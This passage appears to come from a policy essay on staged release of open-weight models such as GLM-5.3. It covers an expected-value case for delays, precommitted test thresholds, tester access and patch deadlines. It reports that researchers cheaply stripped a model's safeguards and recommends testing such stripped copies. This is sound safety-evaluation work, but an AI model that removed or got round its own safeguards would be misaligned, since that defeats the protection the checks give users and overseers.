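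Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and that a two-week delay costs users $80 million. If the stage has a 60% chance of revealing the danger and halting the release, the evidence is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 billion = $3 billion. If the developer will publish the model whatever the stage reveals, *d* is zero and the evidence is worth nothing. The stage is then worthwhile only if defenders' repairs are worth more than $80 million. The formula leaves out the benefits lost when a test wrongly halts a safe model, so the tests need to be accurate as well as strict.

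A developer can raise *d* by publishing its test tasks, the existing models it will use for comparison and the scores that would stop the release before the first stage begins. Z.ai, for example, could have promised to withhold GLM-5.3's weights if a stripped copy completed simulated network attacks that no existing stripped open model could complete. That promise would have made a bad result much harder to explain away.

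The stripped copy should be part of the first stage, because monitored use cannot replace it. Anthropic's researchers spent a few thousand dollars stripping GLM-5.3, which suggests that the expense is small for a company that can train such a model. Testers should also examine compressed copies, which can behave differently from the original. Cornelißen reports that another company, Unsloth, offered compressed versions of GLM-5.3 from the day of its release, the smallest taking up 217 gigabytes instead of about 1,500.

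Outside testers need full access to the weights and enough time to use it. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release and published its GLM-5.3 assessment 20 days after release. Even if Z.ai had given CAISI the GLM-5.3 weights on August 14, two weeks would probably have been too short for similar work. A stage should therefore end when the agreed tests are complete, not on a preset date. The LLaMA leak is a good reason to use few testers, or to have them work on the developer's machines under terms that let them modify the model freely and publish what they find.

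If repairs are one purpose of the stage, the developer also needs a way to measure them. It could delay the release until software makers have fixed a stated share of the most serious flaws its partners found. The delay would need a limit, perhaps the usual 90 days, or one company that never repaired its software could block the release indefinitely.

A failed test has to halt the release unless new evidence overturns the result, and someone other than the developer should confirm that the conditions for resuming have been met. During a halt, customers could keep using the model through an API or hosted fine-tuning while the developer worked on the problem, though a hospital that can't send its records to a provider would have to wait for the weights. The halt should also apply to smaller versions with similar abilities, so that a developer cannot hold back its largest model while publishing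 one that is nearly as dangerous.
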